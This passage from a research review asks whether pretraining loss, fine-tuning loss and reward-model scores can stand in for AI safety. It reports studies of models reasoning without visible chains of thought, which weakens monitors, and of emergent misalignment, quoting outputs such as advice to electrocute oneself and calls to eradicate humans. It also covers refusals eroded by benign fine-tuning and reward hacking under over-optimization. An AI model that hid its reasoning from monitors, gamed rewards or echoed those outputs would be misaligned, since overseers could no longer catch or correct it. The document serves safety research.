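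Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a reasoning benchmark. Its overall performance dropped to that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

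These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the learning rate could have caused some of the difference. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. With more pretraining, the loss after adding noise fell at first, then rose once this growing sensitivity outweighed the gains from further pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed, sufficiently high learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve.

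Gentler fine-tuning can limit the damage, but it can also limit how much the model learns. This may make safety training difficult, because it has to change a model's behavior without destroying what the model knows.

The experiments resemble the surrogate paradox, since an intervention improved the base model and worsened the finished one. However, the finished models were tested on instruction following and general ability, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well safety training works. The decline also did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models might decline after longer pretraining, or the effect might be too small to matter for them.

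### Monitorability

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, often with the help of another model, for signs that the model will do something harmful. This works better when a problem is hard enough that the model has to write down its reasoning to solve it.

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower base-model perplexity are better at reasoning without writing the reasoning down. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the ability is strongly correlated with base-model perplexity. A lower loss is therefore a warning sign for chain-of-thought monitorability.

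A model that can reason silently may not do so when it matters, and Wang and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. They studied a second proxy, how well a model can control the content of its chain of thought, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. Based on both proxies, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

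Later training can change this relationship, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training step that teaches the model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. Across three benchmarks, this step made safety-relevant behavior easier for monitors to predict. It also largely restored monitorability in models previously trained to be harder to monitor.

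### Judging loss as a surrogate

Base-model loss is fixed once pretraining ends, so it cannot capture any effect that later training has on safety. By Prentice's definition, it cannot be a surrogate for safety when evaluating later training. At most, it could be a surrogate when evaluating changes to pretraining.

Even there, most of the evidence consists of correlations across models that differ in size, data, age and later training all at once. To estimate the trial-level association, researchers would need to change pretraining in many ways, give every resulting model the same later training, and measure the effects on both loss and safety. The most informative comparisons would be between models with equal loss, for example with and without a data filter, because any consistent difference in safety between them would be an effect that loss doesn't capture.

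Researchers would also have to analyze each safety property separately. As loss falls, models have more hazardous knowledge and do more reasoning without writing it out, but chat models may also answer more truthfully. Combining these properties into one safety score could make opposite effects cancel out.

Loss is easier to defend as a warning of capability, which is closer to how Pachocki proposes to use it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. This use requires models with loss above the limit to stay less capable, but it does not require lower loss to mean a safer model. Developers would have a strong incentive to make their models more capable without crossing the limit.

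Pretraining already optimizes loss, and general capability has kept improving as loss has fallen. A limit on how low loss could go would reverse the incentive, since a developer would then want the most capable model it could build at a given loss. Lorica notes that developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov estimates that the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress if the trend in open models carried over. Developers might also raise the measured loss artificially. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

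## Fine-tuning loss and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning loss measures how well a model imitates its training examples, so it can fall while the model's answers to other requests get much worse. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples behaves harmfully across a broad range of requests.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humans, as Domingues, Akhtar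 and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as testing a security scanner.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

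### What the loss curves cover

Developers usually plot training loss, measured on the examples that update the model, and validation loss, measured on examples held back from the same dataset. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is memorizing the training examples. If both fall and then flatten, it has learned most of what it can from the data.

When a model is fine-tuned on insecure code, a lower validation loss means that it predicts insecure answers more accurately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used 5,400 coding examples for training and 600 for validation, so neither the training loss nor the validation loss covers answers about violence, power or anything else outside programming. Schreiber and Goldstein note that validation loss tracks performance on the task but not the decline in alignment.

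In the control with legitimate requests, the model learns to predict exactly the same answers but does not become misaligned. Giordani (2025) found in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the losses on individual tokens followed different patterns under the two kinds of request. A developer who plots only the average loss would not see those patterns.

Loss on harmful answers might be more useful than loss on the fine-tuning data. Giordani calculated the probability that three versions of a Qwen model gave to an answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The probability was low for the instruction-tuned version. After further training on insecure code, it was much higher and close to the base model's. A developer could track the loss on a collection of such answers during fine-tuning and treat a fall as a warning. To serve as a surrogate, though, this loss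 would have to predict what models write across many fine-tuning runs.

Developers also often plot the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the model's weights. Earlier work had linked a spike in the gradient norm to the onset of misalignment, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no clear spike when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

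### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether misalignment develops along with the narrow skill or after it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They used two random seeds for the open models, though one model had results for only one seed, and saved checkpoints every few steps during runs of about 40 steps.

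Their alignment test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued this sentence with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code version, so that they would not count damage that fine-tuning causes even when the code is secure.

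GPT-4o was clearly affected, scoring 77 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 90 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. Three more became misaligned with one seed, for a total of seven affected runs among the open models.

For each of these runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment. They then measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had already learned:

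skill learned = (initial security score − current score) / (initial security score − final score).

| Model | Seed | Latest checkpoint without significant misalignment | Skill learned by then | Final alignment gap (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
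| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the skill by that checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped there and kept at least 90 percent of the skill without measurable misalignment. The right step to stop at ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it moved from 24 to 12 with a different seed, so stopping every run after the same number of steps would not work.

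DeepSeek-V3.1 shows most clearly that the skill developed before the misalignment. By step 8, after about 1,000 examples, it had learned 93.3 percent of the skill in the first run. The alignment gap was still near zero, though it would have been about 2.9 points (0.933 × 3.06) if misalignment had grown in proportion to skill. The gap opened during the remaining 32 steps, which added less than 7 percent of the skill. In the second run, the skill had reached its final level by step 8, and a gap of 4.42 points developed afterward.

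Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artifact of overtraining. They could not test early stopping on GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 3 percent of its default, which kept 97.7 percent of the skill and removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some further evidence that training length matters. Its method penalizes changes in selected internal features during fine-tuning. This prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

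### Limits of the overtraining explanation

Seven affected runs from five models are limited evidence for a general rule. The definition of a safe checkpoint is also lenient. A checkpoint passes whenever the difference is not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05), so a noisy result can pass even if the difference is large. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished one run with a difference of 1.34 points, which did not count as misalignment (p = 0.205), while a difference of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B did. The search also takes the latest checkpoint that passes, so one late checkpoint that passes by chance can make early stopping look better than it is. A margin set in advance, as in the stricter test of Prentice's fourth criterion, would guard against both problems.

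The scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same completions, its agreement with Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That is slightly below the conventional minimum of 0.667.

Other tests detected damage that the alignment test missed. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 insecure-code runs, nearly twice as many as showed emergent misalignment. Early stopping avoided this in 11 of them, but in the other two the model had learned less than 6 percent of the task by the latest safe checkpoint. Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately. After training on insecure code, the models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most used in this research, but discriminatory answers had risen by 18 percent of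 the maximum possible increase. Some of the checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein call safe might also fail a broader test.

The gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned was much smaller with medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6 percent of the total fall in training loss, and no model reached 90 percent without misalignment. The coding figure measures skill rather than loss, so the two are not strictly comparable. Reckless medical advice already endangers people, so learning to give it overlaps with what the alignment test measures. Early stopping may work best when the training data seem least related to the harm.

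Early stopping can also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behavior, such as a system prompt telling the model to be evil. With that prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36 percent than to the fully trained version's 74 percent. Under several such prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained version and 21 to 27 percent for the secure-code version. The ordinary alignment test had therefore missed much of what Qwen3-235B had learned by the time training stopped.

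### Whether broad misalignment lowers the loss

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than a narrow change, such as writing insecure code while otherwise behaving as before. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their view that general misalignment is also more stable and has a lower loss. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post by Hao and Andrews, likewise describes the generally misaligned solution as consistently reaching lower loss.

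If lower fine-tuning loss went with broader misalignment, a developer who chose the run with the lowest loss would tend to choose the more broadly misaligned model. This would be worse for developers than an uninformative loss curve.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned three models on several kinds of bad data. In most cases, lower loss on the training data went with more misalignment elsewhere. In some cases, including Phi-4 trained on risky financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then leveled off.

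Another experiment tested whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad harm. It used one model, one dataset of financial advice, and 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training. None produced meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower loss. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, no run scored more than about 1.5 points out of 100 above a run with higher loss. Runs with higher loss tended to be better aligned, with a correlation between loss and alignment score of 0.84 on these questions and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions.

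These results may conflict less with Schreiber and Goldstein's than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiment used bad advice, and in the similar medical case, Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment developed alongside the task. The clearest delay in misalignment came from insecure code and a 671-billion-parameter model, about 20 times the size of Zhang and colleagues' largest models. Changing the learning schedule also tests something different from stopping a run early. Still, the evidence does not support a general rule that models learn the narrow task first.

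### Safety loss from benign data

Fine-tuning can also damage safety when the training data are benign. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that such training could make an aligned model more willing to comply with harmful requests. The loss cannot show this change because, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains, developers calculate it on data that contain no harmful content or refusals.

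In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often benign fine-tuning makes chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models using five benign datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. After a short run on general instructions or coding exercises, it complied with 34 to 59 percent when only a small added set of weights was trained, and 54 to 84 percent when all of its weights were updated.

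The effect of fine-tuning depended on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained on it with the lighter method. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Results varied by up to 26 points between versions that differed only in their random seed, so testing one run may reveal little about another run with the same setup.

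Early stopping looks less promising here. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, compliance with harmful requests typically rose 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps and 22 points by the end. If a developer waited for the loss to level off before stopping, the model would already refuse fewer harmful requests.

Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment can also occur separately. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, GPT-4o was much more deceptive after training on insecure code. It still refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.0 percent after training on secure code, so a refusal test alone would have missed most of the damage.

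### Screening the training data

Since the loss gives no warning, a developer might inspect the data instead. This can work for obvious problems such as insecure code, but the benign datasets above would pass most checks. One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, made up of the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, would also pass. Training on these answers also caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-voted answers.

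Small differences in presentation can matter as much as content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Changing the format alone reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. Rao and colleagues found that surface features such as answer length strongly affected both misalignment and attempts to reverse it with good examples. A screen that checks only whether each answer is harmful would miss these effects.

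In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of that model's traits, even a harmful one, although the outputs seem unrelated to it. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model. Anthropic warns that filtering may not prevent this even in principle, because statistical patterns in the data seem to transmit the trait. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

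Developers may be able to screen datasets better by predicting their likely effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rates features of a dataset that earlier research has linked to emergent misalignment, such as whether the examples teach a coherent bad character. The method then flags the examples that would contribute most to misalignment. Before relying on such forecasts, developers would still need to check that they predict the results of safety tests on new fine-tuning runs.

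### Fine-tuning loss as a surrogate

Training DeepSeek-V3.1 for another 32 steps barely changed its coding skill but made the model much more dangerous. Coding skill therefore fails Prentice's definition of a surrogate and cannot mediate the effect of longer training on safety.

The same argument applies to loss if loss levels off along with skill. However, loss may keep falling slightly after skill levels off. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss, so a small further drop from an already low loss could matter.

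To interpret a decline in fine-tuning loss, developers need to know what the model was trained on. Lower loss on bad advice usually goes with a more harmful model, while lower loss on secure code mostly means better code. This resembles Schultzberg's construction, in which the link between surrogate and outcome reverses from one intervention to the next. Losses on different datasets are also not comparable, so developers cannot use loss to choose between two sets of training data, which is often the choice that matters most for safety.

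Emergent misalignment also depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on the same 13 datasets with largely the same recipe. Ministral-3-14B moved an average of 57 percent of the way toward the worst possible misbehavior, although some of that movement may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B moved 0.1 percent of the way, even though its training converged normally.

Loss can still help a developer decide when to stop training, because once it has leveled off, further training adds little skill and may add misalignment. The model may already be unsafe by then, so the developer has to test checkpoints from the beginning of the run onward, checking whether the model refuses harmful requests and how it answers questions outside the training task.

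## Reward-model scores

Fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples that developers supply. A reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself, so its scores should be closer to what developers care about. Developers track the average score of these answers during training, but this average can mislead because training optimizes it. When they choose a reward model, they look at its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy can also mislead, because developers usually measure it on answers unlike those the language model goes on to produce in training.

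### Fitting and using a reward model

Most developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of being preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that was actually chosen. It is 0.20 if that answer was A and 1.70 if it was B. Fitting lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

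Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 points to every score does not change its result. An average reward of 12 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and developers cannot compare scores from two reward models without putting them on a common scale.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to maximize

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting point.

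The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which can be very weak. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), λ was 0.001 and typically the KL divergence stayed below 100 and the penalty under 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point difference in score moves a preference from 50 percent to only 52.5 percent.

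The same researchers scored a few thousand AI replies that people had labeled as harmful or harmless, and the harmful ones scored significantly lower. This is evidence that reward correlates with safety across replies. Reinforcement learning depends on the much stronger claim that reward still predicts safety once developers train a model to increase it.

### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how that stronger claim fails. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

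They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, with no further training. The other way was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

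Here a describes how strongly optimization improves the answers at first, and b describes how quickly the gains erode. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-n reaches its peak at d = 5, where the gold reward is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10, the gold reward is back to zero. The proxy score keeps rising, so the training curve doesn't show where the gold reward peaks.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. A worse proxy is much easier to over-optimize. With b = 0.25, the gain peaks at only 1.0, at d = 2, which a developer would reach with about 150 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at d = 2.7, and falls to zero at d = 7.4.

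Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000 before seeing them, and the predictions held. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

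Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the original comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

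Short training runs can therefore give false confidence to anyone validating reward as a surrogate. Before the gold reward peaks, changes that raise the proxy score also raise the gold reward, and the trial-level association might look excellent, but the relationship reverses after the peak.

Developers have no gold model, but they can get a partial warning by fitting two reward models to separate halves of their comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers trained policies on one reward model and also scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but then the second fell below the first. Human workers' ratings improved during training but also failed to match the reward model's predictions. But two reward models can share the same errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an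 improvement is real. As a remedy, the researchers collected new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and fit a new reward model. With equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred a policy trained this way, although this experiment covered only helpfulness.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why this works. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is b d log k higher than with a single reward model. In the example where the gain had vanished at d = 7.4, four rounds would give a gain of about 5.1. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

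The gold model is also a simplification. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they really want. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the formulas may not hold for models that can. Researchers have found similar over-optimization curves in direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model.

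### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model fitted to more comparisons should tolerate more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain can be at most roughly

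σ √(2 × min(K, ln(pM))),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. A KL budget beyond ln(pM) buys nothing that the data can support, and it risks over-optimization.

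The safe budget therefore grows very slowly with the data. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, and 300,000 support about 12.6. Five hundred times as much data about doubles the budget and raises the largest possible gain by 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fit about equally well (0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or actual policy training.

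The result may matter more for safety than for general quality, because comparisons about harmful requests are usually a small part of the data. Nobody has tested this, but if the formula applied to each kind of request separately, and 1 percent of 300,000 comparisons concerned harmful requests, the budget for those requests would be about 8 instead of 12.6. A run that stopped at the right point for ordinary requests could then already be over-optimized on harmful ones.

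### Whether a KL penalty helps

Strengthening the KL penalty is the obvious way to stay within a budget, but researchers disagree about how much it achieves. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early, but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from where it started. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

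In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that whether penalizing a policy for moving away from the starting model keeps it useful depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If these errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, the best policies keep improving as the developer loosens the penalty. If they are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a penalty. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to make extreme errors very rarely, but they warn that future sources of reward may make them more often.

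Another criticism is that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy without correcting the flaw. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" and notes that some recent large training runs succeeded with no explicit penalty. At least one of these runs used rule-based rewards, so its success is weak evidence that the penalty can be dropped safely when the reward model is learned.

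Other evidence favors the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several methods, each tuned to its best strength. Training without a safeguard usually improved only modestly on the starting model, and a KL penalty did fairly well. Gradient regularization, an alternative safeguard, did better in most cases, especially with weak reward models. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because a penalty that works like early stopping still helps a developer who would otherwise train for too long.

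### Test-set accuracy and results after training

Training a language model just to evaluate a reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models by accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

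Scores on this benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven general tasks.

The results after reinforcement learning were much less informative. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, a version of the open model Tulu 3. Very poor reward models led to worse policies, but policy performance barely varied among reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5. Several of the highest scorers helped little or not at all. These were built on a Llama model that shared a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the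 model itself.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested benchmarks against real users' preferences. They had nine reward models rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each model's rankings to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B by direct preference optimization. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 blind votes. The original Llama model scored 1178. The trained versions scored between 1172 and 1216, and four of them scored slightly below the original. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring version.

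Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories where each reward model did worst, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. But with only nine reward models, the 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes.

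In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) again used a gold reward as the outcome. They fitted ten reward models to data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They then calculated how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy achieved when it trained on a proxy instead of the gold model.

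| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven general tasks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine general tasks | Nearly flat from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimization | User votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward | 0.75 |
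| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.64 |

IQWiG's standard for medical surrogates counts an association as high only if its lower confidence limit is at least 0.85. None of these associations meets that standard, since the best has a lower limit of about 0.82.

Later benchmarks have had similar problems. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward from training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own benchmark and PPO results, and no more than 0.14 for two other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) takes a more promising approach for reward models that explain their verdicts, counting a verdict as correct only if the explanation is also sound. On one dataset, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.95 with results after training, while plain accuracy predicted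 them only weakly.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt.

Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.1 and −0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the reward variance is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If both reward models use the same scale, the second provides only a weak signal for changing the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance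 by a factor of 100 raises this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues compressed the differences between a gold reward model's scores without changing any ranking. The compressed model had perfect accuracy, but over six passes through the data it improved the policy much less than several reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. During the first passes, one imperfect proxy improved the policy more than the gold reward model itself did. Across six reward models, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of the compressed model, and the researchers do not claim that accuracy is harmful in general.

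A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but its errors kept those gains from carrying over to gold reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted gold reward better than either did alone (0.94). The best reward model also differed between policies because variance depends on the policy's answers, so a single leaderboard can't show which reward model is best for every policy.

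Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than results after reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly under best-of-n, but two of them quickly led to worse policies under PPO.

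Low variance could be a particular problem for rare harms. If a policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer scores 2 points below the rest, the difference adds only about 0.004 to the reward variance. Training might remove the behavior slowly, even with an accurate reward model.

Accuracy also averages over good and bad answers, while training moves the policy toward high-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how faithful the proxy is among the best answers. Wen and colleagues similarly found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, but predicted best-of-n results better when they compared a middling answer with a poor one.

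### Harmlessness and refusals

Most of these studies measured gold reward or general quality, so they provide little direct evidence about safety. Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts before training. The best reward models score above 95 percent on the safety part of RewardBench 2, but none of the seven tasks in its best-of-16 test measures harmful behavior. Wen and colleagues reported results for safety prompts separately. Accuracy on those prompts had a rank correlation with the gold reward retained on them of 0.69 for best-of-n and 0.53 for PPO. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted the same outcomes about equally well (0.71 and 0.52), so a specialized safety test added almost no predictive value.

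*Legend* (2024) comes closer to measuring safety outcomes. It describes a way to label how much safer one answer is than another, which raised the accuracy of safety reward models by 1 to 5 percent. Policies that used the improved reward models for best-of-n gave more harmless answers, particularly when n was large. This is encouraging evidence that reward-model accuracy can stand in for safety outcomes, but only for best-of-n.

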